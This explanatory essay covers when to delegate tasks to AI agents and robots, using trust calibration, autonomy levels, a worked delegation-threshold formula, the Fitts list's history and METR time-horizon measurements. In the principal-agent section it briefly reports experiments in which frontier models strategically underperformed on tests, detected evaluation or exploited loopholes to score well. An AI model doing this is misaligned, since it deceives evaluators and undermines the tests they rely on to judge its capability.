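# Tracking change in machine capability to revise delegation and trust

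## What is being decided when a task is handed to a machine?

Delegation to a machine means giving a robot or an AI system a task together with some authority over how to do it. A driver delegates by letting the car steer itself on the motorway, a warehouse by sending a robot to fetch a box, and a traveller by asking software to book a trip and letting it choose the flight. The Fitts list of 1951, a table of what people do better and what machines do better, was an early attempt to settle which jobs to hand over. No answer lasts very long, because developers ship new versions and firms move the same robot into different buildings.

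Suppose a traveller has to be in Lisbon on Tuesday and hands the job of getting her there to an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, code or other software. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the field has no standard definition of the term. OpenAI speaks of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own steps and tool use. The Lisbon agent fits both descriptions. It searches for flights, compares fares, fills in the passport details and pays.

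### Authority, capability and propensity

A traveller who asks the agent for a list of flights delegates very little, since she still chooses and pays. She delegates more if she gives it her card number. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing a job and assigning the parts, so somebody has to settle who answers for the outcome.

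Whether the agent should have the card number depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. *Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, under stated conditions. For example, the agent might find a valid itinerary for 95 of 100 test trips when given a working browser. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do in practice, including whether it stays within the limits its user set. An agent with that score could still sometimes buy a non-refundable ticket after the traveller told it to ask first, and getting better at finding fares would not fix this.

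Economists study a human version of this as the principal-agent problem, in which one person hands a task to another whose motives differ from hers. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They expect trouble from badly specified objectives, and from systems that exploit loopholes to score well without doing what the designers wanted. But they also cite controlled experiments in which frontier language models strategically underperformed on tests or detected that they were being evaluated. The words "when it tries" therefore matter, because a test result may understate what a system can do and may be a poor guide to what it does when nobody is testing it.

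### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is the traveller's expectation that the agent will do what she relies on it to do, and *trustworthiness* is how far the agent deserves that expectation on a given task. *Reliance* is what she does with the booking, whether she accepts it unseen, checks it or overrides it.

A person's reliance on a machine may not match her trust in it. In the review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that a person holds when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Her beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, but she acts on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on is more trouble than it saves. A traveller with too much else to do may accept a booking she has doubts about. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling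 of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) note that nobody can measure trust directly and that researchers often use acts of reliance as a stand-in. They asked their subjects to rate their trust instead, which avoids that problem but relies on self-reports.

Lee and See distinguish three things trust can rest on, which are performance, process and purpose. Performance is the agent's record, such as getting its last twenty bookings right. Process is how the system works, for instance whether it checks connection times before it compares prices. Purpose is why somebody built it, and a traveller might reasonably feel differently about an agent that an airline supplies. Lee and See report that trust based on several of these can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile.

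### Relying too much and relying too little

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Lee and See compare this with paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so put the benefits of the automation at risk. The crew's error was over-reliance and the mill operators' was under-reliance, which specialists usually call misuse and disuse, after a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley.

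Under-reliance can be dangerous, but it is easy to mistake for caution because it leaves no obvious sign of harm. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, give the example of drivers who distrust a car's automation and keep control even though the automation would drive more safely overall.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches a machine's trustworthiness on each task. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of a person's trust against the automation's capability. Points above the line are overtrust, which may lead to over-reliance, and points below it are distrust, which may lead to under-reliance.

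A person's trust can fail to match an agent's capability in more than one way. Her trust may be too coarse, which Lee and See call poor resolution. For example, the agent's success rate may climb from 60% to 99% while her confidence barely changes. Her trust may also lack specificity, so that she trusts the whole system when only some parts deserve it. An agent that is excellent on fares but unreliable on visa rules deserves more trust on fares. Trust can also lack specificity over time. If an airline redesigns its website and the agent begins to misread dates, trust based only on the agent's long-run average will adjust too slowly.

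Many users seem to start out with a poor sense of how far to rely on AI agents. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues whose participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own part was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it.

### Degrees of delegation

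Most real choices fall somewhere between handing over everything and handing over nothing. An *autonomy level* is a defined degree of independence, and designers usually define it by what the human still does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then asked which functions of a system to automate as well as how far to automate each. Gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out can each sit at a different level. For example, software might do all the searching for a trip while the traveller does all the buying.

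Road vehicles have their own scale, the J3016 standard of the engineering body SAE International. It runs from Level 0, with no driving automation, to Level 5, where a vehicle can drive itself wherever a person could. At Level 2 the driver must supervise the whole time. At Level 3 the system does the driving and the driver takes over on request. A Level 4 vehicle can drive without anyone ready to take over, but only inside its *operating domain*, the places, conditions and situations in which its makers intend it to work.

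For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that is left to the user. Applied to the Lisbon trip, their scale looks like this:

| Level | User's role | What the traveller still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the trip and makes the choices; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the booking, and can take over at any time |
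| 3 | Consultant | States preferences and asks for changes while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off, for instance before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent works at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a weaker agent can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. The nominal level can also mislead, because approvers may stop paying attention and sign whatever comes up, which Feng and colleagues worry about. A traveller who does this is in effect an observer.

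### The delegation threshold

Even with perfectly calibrated trust, the traveller would still have to decide whether to delegate. She may know that the agent gets 95 trips in 100 right and be unsure whether that is enough. The answer depends on how bad a failure would be for her and on what she saves by delegating.

Let H be the cost of doing the task herself, in time and money, and assume for the moment that she always succeeds. Delegating costs her c, which covers instructing the agent and checking its work. A failure that slips past the check costs L. Write p for the success rate, counted after checking, so that 1 − p is the chance of an uncaught failure. Delegating then costs c + (1 − p)L on average, and it is the cheaper course when

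c + (1 − p)L < H.

Taking c from both sides and dividing by L gives 1 − p < (H − c)/L, or

p > 1 − (H − c)/L.

The right-hand side is the *delegation threshold*, the success rate above which handing over a given task costs less, on average, than doing it oneself. The traveller saves H − c when all goes well, so (H − c)/L is the failure rate at which the average loss from failures equals that saving.

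If H is 100 and c is 20, delegating saves 80. When an uncaught failure costs 400, roughly a rebooked flight and a hotel night, that saving covers one failure in five, so the threshold is 80%. When a failure would lose her a contract worth 8,000, the saving covers only one failure in a hundred, and the threshold is 99%. She should therefore let an agent with a 95% success rate book the ordinary trip but book the contract trip herself, even though the work is the same kind. Over-reliance can now be defined exactly as delegating a task when the machine's success rate is below the threshold, and under-reliance as keeping a task when the rate is above it.

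When a failure only means doing the job oneself after all, L equals H, and a success rate above 20% is enough to justify delegation. This is why it can make sense to let a coding agent attempt a repair that will probably be discarded. When c is as large as H, no success rate is high enough. Tomašev and colleagues make a corresponding point about critical work, where rigorous monitoring can cost so much that a human delegate is cheaper. Two of the task characteristics they list correspond to terms in the formula. Verifiability determines c, since a mathematical proof is easier to check than open-ended research. Reversibility determines L, since a sent email can't be deleted the way a draft can.

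Assuming that the human always succeeds favours the human. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses expected value to analyse a narrower choice, whether a person or a machine should watch for faults, and includes error rates for both. Here, if the traveller succeeds with probability h, and her own slips also cost L, the threshold drops to h − (H − c)/L. With h at 97%, the agent needs a 96% success rate on the contract trip, down from 99% when the human was assumed to be flawless. Anyone whom a single loss of 8,000 would ruin has reason to require a higher rate than the formula gives, because the formula deals in averages.

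Changing the autonomy level changes both c and p. Suppose, with invented figures, that the traveller spends 20 as an approver and gets a success rate of 99.5%, but spends 5 as an observer and gets 97%. On the ordinary trip, approving costs 22 on average and observing costs 17, so her approvals are not worth the time they take. On the contract trip, approving costs 60 on average and observing costs 245. Doing the job herself costs 100, so she should delegate that trip if she acts as an approver, but do it herself if she could only observe.

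Any of these quantities can change after the traveller has decided. Suppose an update lifts the agent from 98% to 99.5% while c stays at 20. On the contract trip, the average cost of delegating falls from 180 to 60, and a refusal that used to be right becomes under-reliance. On the ordinary trip, it falls from 28 to 22, but her decision stays the same because the agent had already met that threshold. An update that makes the agent worse, or a move to a region whose booking sites it handles badly, raises the average cost and can turn a decision to delegate that used to be right into over-reliance.

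Delegating can also become the wrong decision when the agent's ability hasn't changed. If more complicated itineraries raise the cost of instructing and checking from 20 to 60, the thresholds rise to 90% and 99.5%, and an agent at 85% should no longer handle even ordinary trips. A tool that cut the cost to 5 would lower them to about 76% and 98.8%. A better booking site lowers H by making the job quicker by hand, which raises the threshold just as a higher checking cost does. A change in the stakes is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because the machine and the routine of using it look the same. If a traveller who is happy with her agent at 95% begins to use it for journeys on which a missed connection costs 8,000 instead of 400, the agent is four points below the threshold for those journeys.

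## How did tasks once judged unsuitable for machines come to be automated?

### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the design of air navigation and traffic control. He and his nine co-authors wanted a general answer to the question of how to divide responsibility between people and machines. One chapter contains the 11 short statements that engineers now call the Fitts list:

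| People surpass present-day machines at | Present-day machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
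| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the Fitts list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. According to a 1997 review cited by De Winter and Dodou (2011) in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, practitioners still used the list and its variants more than any other technique for dividing work between people and machines.

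Critics have complained that the list ignores fatigue, motivation, cost and the organisation around the operator. Dekker and Woods objected in 2002 to the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses", and argued that automating one part of a job changes what the person has to be good at in the rest. In 1997 four specialists formally debated whether anyone could ever allocate functions on a rational basis, and Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues summarised the debate in *Can the allocation of function between humans and machines ever be done* (1998). Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list, and called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading.

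In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked whether humans or machines were better at what each statement in the list described. They surveyed 249 engineering master's students through an electronic voting system and 2,948 people in 103 countries through a crowdsourcing service. Respondents favoured machines in detection, perception and long-term memory, where the 1951 report had favoured people. De Winter and Hancock report no such reversal for improvisation, inductive reasoning or judgement. Their survey recorded opinions, so it is weak evidence of what machines could do in 2015, but it shows that many people no longer shared the 1951 view.

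De Winter and Hancock also found that the 1951 report's authors had anticipated some of these disagreements. They compared humans only with "present-day machines" and added that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Anyone who used the list decades later as a permanent guide was ignoring this caveat. De Winter and Dodou point out that the report's authors also warned that people who merely monitor an automatic system may fail to take over when it breaks down.

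Parts of Fitts' 1951 list still hold. In the experiment behind *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), people and a robot shared a physical task that needed both positioning and force. Participants preferred to guide the position and let the robot supply the force, rather than the reverse, and rated this arrangement more useful and satisfying than working without the robot's help. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of research on people working with machines, nevertheless says traditional allocation models struggle to keep pace with autonomous systems. Both can be true, because machines were already ahead on force in 1951, and most of the change since then has been in abilities where people were ahead.

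The rule also ignores costs, which no update to the list would fix. Its core, which De Winter and Dodou defend, is that automation makes sense only where the machine surpasses the human. Once costs are considered, it can make sense to give a job to a machine that does it slightly worse.

### Arguments from what nobody can write down

Many of the best arguments that a task was unsuitable for machines assume that somebody must be able to describe a skill before a machine can have it. Fitts made this assumption in 1962, reasoning that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could build a machine to do the same. He concluded that failure to build the machine simply shows ignorance of psychology.

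The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most general case that some tasks were unsuitable for machines in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In his view, chess masters and experienced drivers see a situation as a whole and respond to what matters in it without consulting rules. He argued that they can do this because they have bodies, pasts and concerns of their own, and that anyone who tries to write their skill down finds that each rule needs another rule about when to apply it. Dreyfus concluded that programs made of explicit symbols and rules would not work outside well-defined, closed problems.

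Dreyfus's argument held up well as a criticism of the AI of his time. De Winter and Dodou wrote in 2011 that the promises of the 1960s were still unfulfilled. But the inference from "nobody can state the rules" to "no computer can do it" failed. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no master's intuition and instead searched enormous numbers of positions. Neural networks, which adjust themselves to examples, did not need stated rules. Dreyfus treated them as a separate case in his 1992 edition, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human-like bodies and needs.

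The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied a similar argument to driving in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). A driver turning left across oncoming traffic sees cars, traffic lights, shopfronts and perhaps a police officer, and has to judge which of them pose a hazard. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that would reproduce what the driver does. Evidence from that year supported them. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and no entrant covered even eight miles of the course, which was about 140 miles long. The following year, five vehicles finished a desert course of similar length, and robotaxis now turn left across traffic in several American cities. They do so even though nobody has discovered a complete set of rules for the turn, which Levy and Murnane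 had wrongly assumed a driverless car would need.

The economist David Autor named the problem in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Someone can break an egg neatly or write a persuasive paragraph without being able to explain how, so they can't give a programmer the procedure. Autor described two ways around this. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the machine needs little flexibility, or they can let it infer the unstated rules from examples. He expected limited progress on both, and suspected that systems that learn might be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. His premise about what people can explain still stands. He underestimated how much machines would learn from examples, at least for writing persuasive paragraphs, but his worry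 about exceptions has held up better.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that machine learning would eventually handle most tasks for which there was enough data, routine or not. They identified three "engineering bottlenecks" that would limit automation: perception and manipulation, especially in cluttered places; creative intelligence; and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to score 702 occupations based on nine characteristics related to the bottlenecks. They estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, over perhaps a decade or two.

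Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creativity was stating human creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. This relied on the earlier premise, which failed here too, because language and image models learned a usable approximation of those values from human work without anyone stating them. The manipulation bottleneck has a different basis. A model that writes good prose may still be no help to a robot reaching into a cramped cupboard, so overcoming one bottleneck is little reason to dismiss the others.

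### How the barriers fell

Learning from examples did the most to weaken these arguments, and image recognition is a well-documented case. In the ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that had learned the visual features of each category from about 1.2 million labelled pictures, without anyone specifying those features. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

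In Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*, the economist Ajay Agrawal says that when prediction becomes cheap, people use more of it where they already relied on it, as in fraud detection at banks. He says they also start to treat other problems as prediction, such as driving, translation and producing language. A translation program can predict what a human translator would write without a linguist supplying a full grammar. But prediction requires examples, which are scarce for rare situations. This is one reason to take Autor's worry about exceptions seriously.

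Engineers can also change the surroundings to suit the machine. Autor's example was Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012. A robot that picked goods in an ordinary warehouse would have to cope with people, clutter and thousands of different shapes. Kiva's designers kept people out of the storage area, put markers on the floor for the robots to navigate by, and stored the goods on movable shelves. The robot only had to slide under a shelf and carry it to a person, who still picked out the goods.

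Roads proved much harder to adapt. iCar's *בלי ידיים* ("No Hands"), a Hebrew history of the driverless car, recounts how General Motors, RCA, Ford and others developed "electronic roads" in the 1950s and 1960s. Cables, magnets and coils under the asphalt controlled a car's steering and speed. Trials in Nebraska in 1957 and New Jersey in 1960 went well but covered only a few hundred metres. Wiring roads across whole states turned out to be enormously expensive, and the developers gave up. Adapting the surroundings seems to work best where one owner controls a bounded space and uses it heavily. It also leaves the machine dependent on that space, so a Kiva robot's record in its own warehouse is weak evidence of how it would do in a shop.

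A company can often narrow a task to suit a machine, whereas the Fitts list treats each task as fixed, something a machine either can or can't do. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, offers rides within chosen areas and widens them in steps. According to Zvi's *Advancements In Self-Driving Cars*, in late 2025 Waymo was opening freeways to riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and was carrying its own employees to San Francisco's airport before admitting the public. It was testing with safety drivers in some new cities and without them in others. This is Level 4 on the SAE scale, and the operating domain excluded much of what Levy and Murnane's driver might have to face, including any city Waymo hadn't yet prepared for.

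The last obstacle to be overcome was the effort needed to check whether the machine was right. Mathematical proof is a clear example. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof could therefore make many wrong attempts, discard them with little effort, and learn from the ones that passed. Together with a companion program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, much longer than contestants get.

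A system too unreliable to trust with a single attempt can still be useful if it can try many times and its answers are easy to check. Suppose that a system solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that the checker makes no mistakes. The chance of at least one valid solution in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Real attempts are less independent, since a system that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time. A checker also covers only what it checks, and Lean can't verify that a person translated the problem correctly.

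Plenty of ordinary work has no such checker. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may disagree about whether a finished workplace task was done well. For such a task, c in the delegation formula stays high no matter how good the system becomes at producing answers.

### Forecasts that came too early

In late 2016 Hinton, whose network had won the ImageNet contest, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Since then, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised hundreds of AI products for radiology, and hospitals still employ radiologists to work alongside them. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, since he had meant only image analysis, and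 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The forecast treated one task as the whole job. A radiologist also advises on which scan a patient needs, compares the image with the patient's history, discusses it with other doctors and takes responsibility for the report. The advice was also risky because training a radiologist takes years. If medical schools and hospitals had followed it, they couldn't have quickly reversed the decision when the forecast didn't come true on time.

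Even people who understood AI well picked the wrong occupations to worry about first. *Prediction Machines* (2018), which the economist Avi Goldfarb wrote with Agrawal and Joshua Gans, used driving and radiology among its examples of what cheap prediction might disrupt. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb concedes that there are still plenty of radiologists and that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems.

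Driverless cars have the longest record of missed dates. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, the designer Norman Bel Geddes exhibited a city where circuits in the road controlled the cars, which he expected to be real by 1960. Later electronic roads were due on the market by 1975, according to iCar. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. But in a February 2026 filing, Tesla told California's regulator that its "robotaxi" service there used a Level 2 system with a licensed driver still at the wheel, according to a report quoted in DSHR (2026).

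Several of these forecasts followed a successful demonstration. A demonstration shows that a machine can do something at least once, under conditions its makers chose. Forecasters tended to treat the remaining work as minor refinement, when much of it involved handling rare situations, reducing cost, and doing the parts of the job that the demonstration had left out.

### The bet on driverless cars

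Few forecasts have terms precise enough to score. One that does began as a Twitter argument in November 2010 between Lee and the writer Ryan Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) sets out the terms. Lee would win $500 unless, on the girl's 16th birthday in 2026, a person without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three or four hours later. The car had to be generally available, to buy or to hire as a taxi, and nobody could help guide it, from inside or remotely.

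In 2010, Lee doubted that self-driving cars, which then relied on a human to take over in tricky situations, could cope with fog, rain or ice. He also argued that turning a prototype into a product usually takes longer than people expect, especially when a fault can kill. He thought juries would punish a manufacturer after a crash even if its cars were safer than human drivers on average, and he expected timid regulators to delay approval beyond 2026 even if everything else went Avent's way. Sixteen years might be enough to overcome either the technical or the legal hurdles, he added, but the legal debate would not begin in earnest until the cars had a good safety record, so the two delays would add up.

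Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026. He and Avent discussed the result that month on *AI Summer*, the podcast Lee hosts with Dean Ball, and the episode note describes Lee as right for the wrong reasons. He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but logistics and a long tail of unusual situations had done more to slow Waymo's growth.

Zvi quotes Lee on Waymo's options for getting enough cars in 2026: keep converting a Jaguar model that was no longer in production, pay 105% tariffs on imported Zeekrs, or rush in a new Hyundai. But Lee may be conceding too much about regulation, at least for the journey he bet on, which starts in Washington. Waymo's 2026 plans there depended on legal permission, and Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) reports that opposition from unions and local politicians slowed the rollout there and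 in Boston. Permission to pick up a passenger could have decided the bet, however well the car drove.

The result is also weaker evidence about driverless cars than it might seem. By 2026 a person without a licence could ride across San Francisco in a car with nobody at the wheel, which would have astonished many sceptics of 2010. Avent lost because the terms required a journey between cities, wide availability, legality and no outside help, all on the same day. If four such conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 41%. The ban on help over the air might have been a problem by itself, since Waymo uses remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, and a judge would have had to decide whether they "guide" the car.

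### Recording the reason

Lee could tell which of his reasons had held up because he had written them down in 2010. If he had recorded only that driverless cars would not be ready, he would have learned little from winning, and he might have kept overrating regulators elsewhere.

Anyone who decides against delegating a task can do the same. For example, if the traveller won't let an AI agent book her trips because it gets visa rules wrong one time in ten, she should test it again after an update. If checking an itinerary takes as long as planning one, a better score on visa rules doesn't help her much, and she should reconsider when a faster way of checking appears. If her reason is the stakes, as on the contract trip, she should refuse only for trips of that kind. And if her employer forbids the agent to hold a company card, the agent lacks the authority to book, and improving its abilities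 won't change that. If she records only that the task is "unsuitable", she won't be able to tell which of these changes matters.

People have often been wrong to judge a task unsuitable for machines because "nobody can explain how it's done", so that reason deserves particular suspicion. It may still be a sign that examples are scarce or that results are hard to judge. If so, the traveller should write that down instead, because she can check later whether it is still true.

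When a reason for keeping a task from machines no longer holds, the decision needs another look, though it may well stay the same. Better image recognition removed one reason not to let machines read medical scans, but a hospital still had to ask how well a given product worked on its own patients and who would be responsible for a missed tumour.

The reasons for an approval should also be on file. If a warehouse manager lets robots run unsupervised because the floor has markers and people stay out, the manager should record both facts. If the firm later opens the area to staff, the original justification no longer holds, even though the robots work as they did before.

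## How is change in the capability of AI agents measured?

A written reason for not delegating a task to an AI agent is useful only if somebody can tell when it stops being true. If the traveller doesn't let an agent handle her bookings because agents make too many mistakes, she needs a way to compare this year's agents with last year's. The usual measure is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish scores on many benchmarks whenever they release a model.

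### Why a single benchmark runs out

A benchmark can rank systems only while they get some tasks right and others wrong. It reaches *saturation* when it can no longer separate systems because the best ones solve nearly all of its tasks.

Recent benchmarks have not stayed useful for long. When ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find manageable, came out in March 2025, AI systems scored between zero and a few per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Deep Think uses far more computation on each puzzle than an ordinary chatbot does, so some of the rise may come from the extra computation.

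FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Between those dates, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. The corrections can't plausibly account for a rise that large, but they would make a rise of a few points hard to interpret.

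When a test saturates, somebody writes a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a set of separate lines that nobody can join into a long-term trend. In 2013, a chart of speech-recognition scores might have helped someone predict the scores of 2015, but it wouldn't have shown that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. A model with a top score can also have little practical use. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

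### The time horizon

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a longer-lasting measure called the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Because human working time gives very different tests a common scale, METR could combine one-second programming steps with research problems that take an expert eight hours, and plot models from 2019 and 2025 on the same chart.

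METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, mostly with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed when checking the task.

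METR then connects the model to a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and runs it six times on each task. Finally it fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this is a logistic regression that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. One can write the curve as

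p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's predicted success rate, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

A time horizon of two hours describes how hard the tasks are, although people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could split them. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repairs.

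### A worked example from 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, published by The Decoder, reports that the model's time horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

It is easiest to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula gives odds of (h/t)ᵏ. At 80% the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so with h = 289 minutes and t = 27 minutes,

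(289/27)ᵏ = 4, and k = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585.

The curve then predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2ᵏ, or about 1.5.

The contract trip in the traveller's example had a delegation threshold of 99%. At 99% the odds are 99, so

t = 289 / 99^(1/0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes,

or about 7 seconds. On this curve, a model that manages half of all five-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person a few seconds.

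However, nobody has measured that 7-second figure, which comes from extending a curve far beyond the two success rates used to draw it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) explains that measuring a horizon at 95% or higher would take a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect system scores 99%.

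A newer, rougher pair of values gives a very different answer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about 4 hours. Its 50% horizon was around 16 hours, and METR considers its older tasks unreliable beyond that length. These values give k = 1 and imply a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. But if the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon were unchanged, the curve would be flatter and the implied 99% horizon would be under 4 minutes. Extrapolating this far is unwise because a longer 50% horizon would shorten the estimated 99% horizon.

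The curve also averages over tasks that differ in ways other than length. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone giving such an agent a two-hour job may therefore learn more from finding out which group the job belongs to than from the 50% average.

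### How fast the horizon has grown

In Lee's summary of METR's chart, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

By then the best models were solving most of METR's tasks, so the time horizon was itself close to saturation. In November 2026, METR introduced a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report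 that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He gives no margin of error for either figure.

METR has reported several doubling times, which cover different years and are based on different tasks. In January 2026, it introduced a revised task suite called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
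|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original suite | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | Original suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | Original suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 onwards | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | New suite | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The lower rows mostly have shorter doubling times because progress has been faster since 2023 than over the whole period. However, the November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January. It therefore supports the claim that the horizon doubles about three times a year, but doesn't show that the doubling is still speeding up. Some press accounts of the update make the comparison harder by saying that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when METR's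 own figure was about seven.

The two rows for 2023 onwards also show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. The rows share most of their models and many of their tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. These changes lowered its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and shortened the doubling time by 34 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it never had rigid criteria for selecting tasks.

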